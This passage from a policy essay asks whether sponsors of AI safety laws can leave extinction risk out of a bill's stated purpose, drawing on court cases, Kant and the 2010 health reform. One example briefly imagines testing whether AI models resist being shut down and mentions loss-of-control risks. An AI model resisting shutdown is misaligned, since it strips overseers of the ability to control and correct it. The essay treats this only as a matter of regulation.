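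Campaigners who prefer concrete harms have a different reply. They think a law against a visible harm can grow into something wider. Molly Russell, a British girl of 14, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm online. The campaign that followed was about children, but it helped to produce the Online Safety Act of 2023, which gave a regulator broad powers over platforms. Ministers have since extended the act's reach to AI chatbots. Child safety rules for AI could similarly bring in testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which a law on catastrophic risk would also need. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggests learning from climate campaigners, who tied long-term dangers to immediate ones such as traffic pollution, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

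Some opponents of AI companies reject the extinction argument itself. They say they would join a movement against visible harms but not one built on extinction, partly because they think talk of extinction feeds the companies' hype. They see the choice of words as substantive, so a sponsor who wants their help can't simply ask them to overlook it.

Biotechnology regulation gives a reason to doubt that rules written for one danger will extend so easily to another. American agencies had to regulate engineered crops as "plant pests", so they lost authority over a company's crops when it stopped using DNA from pests. A regulator built to protect children from chatbots would have no expertise in biological weapons. It would also have no authority over a model that a company never offers to the public, and some of the worst loss-of-control cases could start with such a model.

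### Do judges shrink a law with no stated purpose?

A softer label can lead courts to read a law more narrowly. In 2007 an officer found undersized fish on John Yates's commercial fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico and told him to bring them to port. Yates had his crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law that makes it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. A fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, but in *Yates v. United States* (2015) five justices held that the law didn't cover fish. Four of them relied partly on the section's heading, which mentions records but no other objects, and on the act's concern with corporate fraud. Congress had passed the act in 2002 in response to the Enron accounting scandal.

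In 2024 the Supreme Court interpreted another of the same act's obstruction provisions, one that prosecutors had used against people who entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A majority of six justices again chose a narrower reading, limiting the provision roughly to interference with evidence, and again referred to Enron.

Judges don't always narrow a law to fit its title or stated purpose. In 1998 the Supreme Court decided whether the Americans with Disabilities Act protected a prisoner whom Pennsylvania had turned away from a boot camp because of his high blood pressure. The state argued that the act's statement of purpose never mentioned prisoners. The court unanimously held that the act covered any "public entity", that a state prison was plainly one, and that a title can't override clear text.

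The difference lies mostly in the wording of the duty. "Public entity" stood alone and was unambiguous. "Tangible object" came at the end of a list of records and documents, which gave judges a reason to look beyond the phrase, and they found that the law was about fraud. This supports what the invented clause suggested, that indirect framing matters more when a duty is loosely worded than when it is precise.

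Leaving out a purpose clause is also safer than including a narrow one. Without a clause, a judge has to infer the law's aim from its duties, its definitions and the debates, and may infer a broad one. If a clause mentions only foreign theft, the judge can easily justify limiting the law to that. The word "security" allows a broader reading than "transparency" or "standards", because losing control of a dangerous machine is a threat to security in the ordinary sense. Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on that breadth.

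Leaving out these words affects agencies sooner than courts. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on car safety, an agency's rule is unlawful if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Suppose an AI security act requires "appropriate safeguards", its findings discuss only spies and hackers, and the agency orders developers to test whether their models resist being shut down. A developer could argue that resistance to shutdown has nothing to do with spies or hackers. The agency could reply that a model its owner can't switch off isn't secure, and it might win, but the findings wouldn't help it justify the rule.

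Leaving out these words makes it easier for an agency to avoid acting. Its head could drop all work on loss of control and truthfully say that Congress never asked for it. Hardly anyone could sue, as with a rule that is too weak. Sponsors can guard against this by writing the danger into the definitions, where it has legal force, as New York's legislators did in the amended RAISE Act.

### May sponsors keep an aim to themselves?

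American courts rarely strike down laws because of legislators' motives. In 1965 Congress made it a crime to destroy a draft card. Some members openly wanted to stop protesters from burning them, but the government defended the law in court as a way to help the draft run smoothly. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise constitutional law over an alleged bad motive, partly because one member's speech doesn't reveal why hundreds of others voted for it. The court examines motive more closely in cases about race or religion, and it holds agencies to a stricter standard. In 2019 it stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's official reason, enforcing voting rights law, seemed contrived. A sponsor can therefore legally keep quiet about why she wants an AI law, but officials who share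 her aim could lose in court if they give a different reason for the rules they write under it.

The moral question is harder. A defender of silence can point out that legislators vote on a bill's text and don't have to agree on the reasons for it. One may support a cycle lane to cut traffic and another to cut emissions. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements" and thinks divided societies depend on them. If a bill requires a laboratory to check whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, everyone can read what it does. A legislator who votes for it to stop terrorists gets the law she voted for, even if its sponsor mainly hopes the laboratory will later help against a rogue AI.

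The best argument against indirect framing comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. By this test, a sponsor who hides her real aim either has no need to, because the bill would pass anyway, or wins only because some members vote for a bill they would reject if they knew the aim.

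A sponsor can have a fair reason to keep "extinction" out of a bill's title, because people sometimes reject good proposals for bad reasons. A senator might favor laboratory tests on their merits and still vote no if commentators called them a demand from people who believe in killer robots. Leaving the word out then removes a stigma without hiding anything the senator needs to judge the tests.

Leaving out the words seems to matter less than whether the hidden aim changes what the law will do and whether the sponsor answers honestly when asked about it. If she expects a friendly agency to interpret "appropriate safeguards" as a halt on training new models, colleagues who thought they were voting for better security have a legitimate complaint. If a member asks whether the bill is really about slowing down AI, she should answer truthfully, and a false answer is a lie whatever the bill's title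 says. Sponsors who intend to answer honestly can still lead with the reason their listener is most likely to share.

### When the aim comes out

If a bill is meant to prevent extinction but doesn't say so, that aim is unlikely to stay secret. The groups that support AI bills publish their fears about extinction and debate tactics on public websites. Trippenbach and colleagues openly explain that campaigns about jobs and children could build support for measures against larger risks. Opponents can quote these statements. Lutnick's complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security" shows that some officials already suspect hidden aims, and a bill that had one would confirm their suspicion.

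The American health reform of 2010 gives an idea of the damage that strategic wording can do. Its text called the charge for going without insurance a penalty, and President Obama denied that it was a tax. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld it as a tax. In videos that surfaced in 2014, Jonathan Gruber, an economist who had advised on the reform, said the drafters had written the bill in a "tortured way" to keep the official budget estimates from treating the charge as a tax. He also called the lack of transparency a "huge political advantage". Opponents played the videos for months, and Gruber apologized to a House committee. Challengers in a later Supreme Court case cited other remarks of his to argue for a reading of the law that would have removed insurance subsidies in most states, but they lost.

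The law survived, but by 2014 millions of people had insurance because of it, and they had a reason to defend it whatever an adviser had said. Its survival therefore doesn't show that the same risk is worth taking with an AI bill. A law against catastrophic AI risk would have no such defenders, because if it worked, nobody could point to the disaster they were spared. Its supporters would depend more on being believed, and would probably have to ask the same legislators for stronger powers as the models improved.
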